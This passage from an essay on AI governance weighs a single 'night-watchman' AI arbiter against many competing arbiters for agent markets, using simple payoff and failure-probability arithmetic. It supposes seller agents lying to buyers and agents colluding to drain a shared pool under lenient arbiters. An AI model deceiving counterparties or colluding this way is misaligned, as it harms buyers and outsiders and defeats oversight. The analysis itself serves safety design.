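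The night-watchman would concentrate power because it needs surveillance, control over rival AI and a monopoly on force. One reader called this "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the narrow code.

This last objection is the most serious, because most of the earlier limits on an arbiter's power would stop working. Owners can't leave a night-watchman for a rival, and nobody can overrule it by force. The amendment procedure works only if the system follows it, so the designers would have to get the rules and the machine right before switching it on. The essay suggests dividing the job among several systems that check one another, but that helps only if they don't share a flaw.

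### One arbiter or many

One reader of the essay suggested separate night-watchmen with their own territories, so that people could move to the one they preferred. The reader thought it was an advantage that some would be more lenient than others. In a market of agents, though, leniency could also attract cheats.

Suppose a seller's agent gains 20 by lying about a product, and the lie costs the buyer 30. A strict arbiter catches half of all lies, a lenient one catches a quarter, and both impose a fine of 50. Lying then brings the seller 20 − 25 = −5 on average under the strict arbiter and 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 under the lenient one.

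If buyers know which arbiter covers a sale, they will expect sellers under the lenient one to lie and will offer 30 less. A seller who lies under the lenient arbiter then ends up 22.5 worse off than an honest seller under the strict one, so sellers have a reason to choose the strict arbiter. If buyers can't tell the arbiters apart, the price doesn't reflect the difference, and the lenient arbiter attracts sellers who lie.

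Informed buyers don't solve the problem when the harm falls on someone outside the deal. If two agents profit from draining a shared pool, both prefer an arbiter that ignores the draining. The same problem arises with price-fixing if the sellers choose the arbiter and the buyers have no say.

*Distributional AGI Safety* warns of a similar "race to the bottom" among agents, though it doesn't analyse competition among arbiters. Safety checks take time and computing power, so safer agents may lose business to careless ones. The paper suggests certificates that let safe agents charge more. Certificates for arbiters could help buyers in the same way, but they wouldn't protect outsiders. The paper's call for international minimum standards with no "safe havens" is more useful for protecting them.

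Another option it discusses is a regulatory market, in which governments set safety goals and licensed private firms compete to enforce them. A government could withdraw the licence of an arbiter that was too lenient. But governments could also compete for arbiters' business by offering lax licences, so this option also needs some agreement between countries.

The choice between one arbiter and many also depends on how far a failure can spread. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every market uses the same design, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. If 100 markets use independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but the chance that they all fail together is close to zero.

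For ordinary trade, many arbiters are therefore safer, because a bad one mostly harms its own customers, who can leave. Fewer are safer if a single failure could harm everyone, as with an engineered virus. The space colonies that Forethought describes face this trade-off, because one flawed night-watchman might let a colony destroy all the others.

Most agent markets are closer to ordinary trade, so they don't need a universal arbiter, only some common rules. Owners should know which arbiter covers a deal before they make it, and every arbiter that controls access to the same shared pool should enforce the same total limit.
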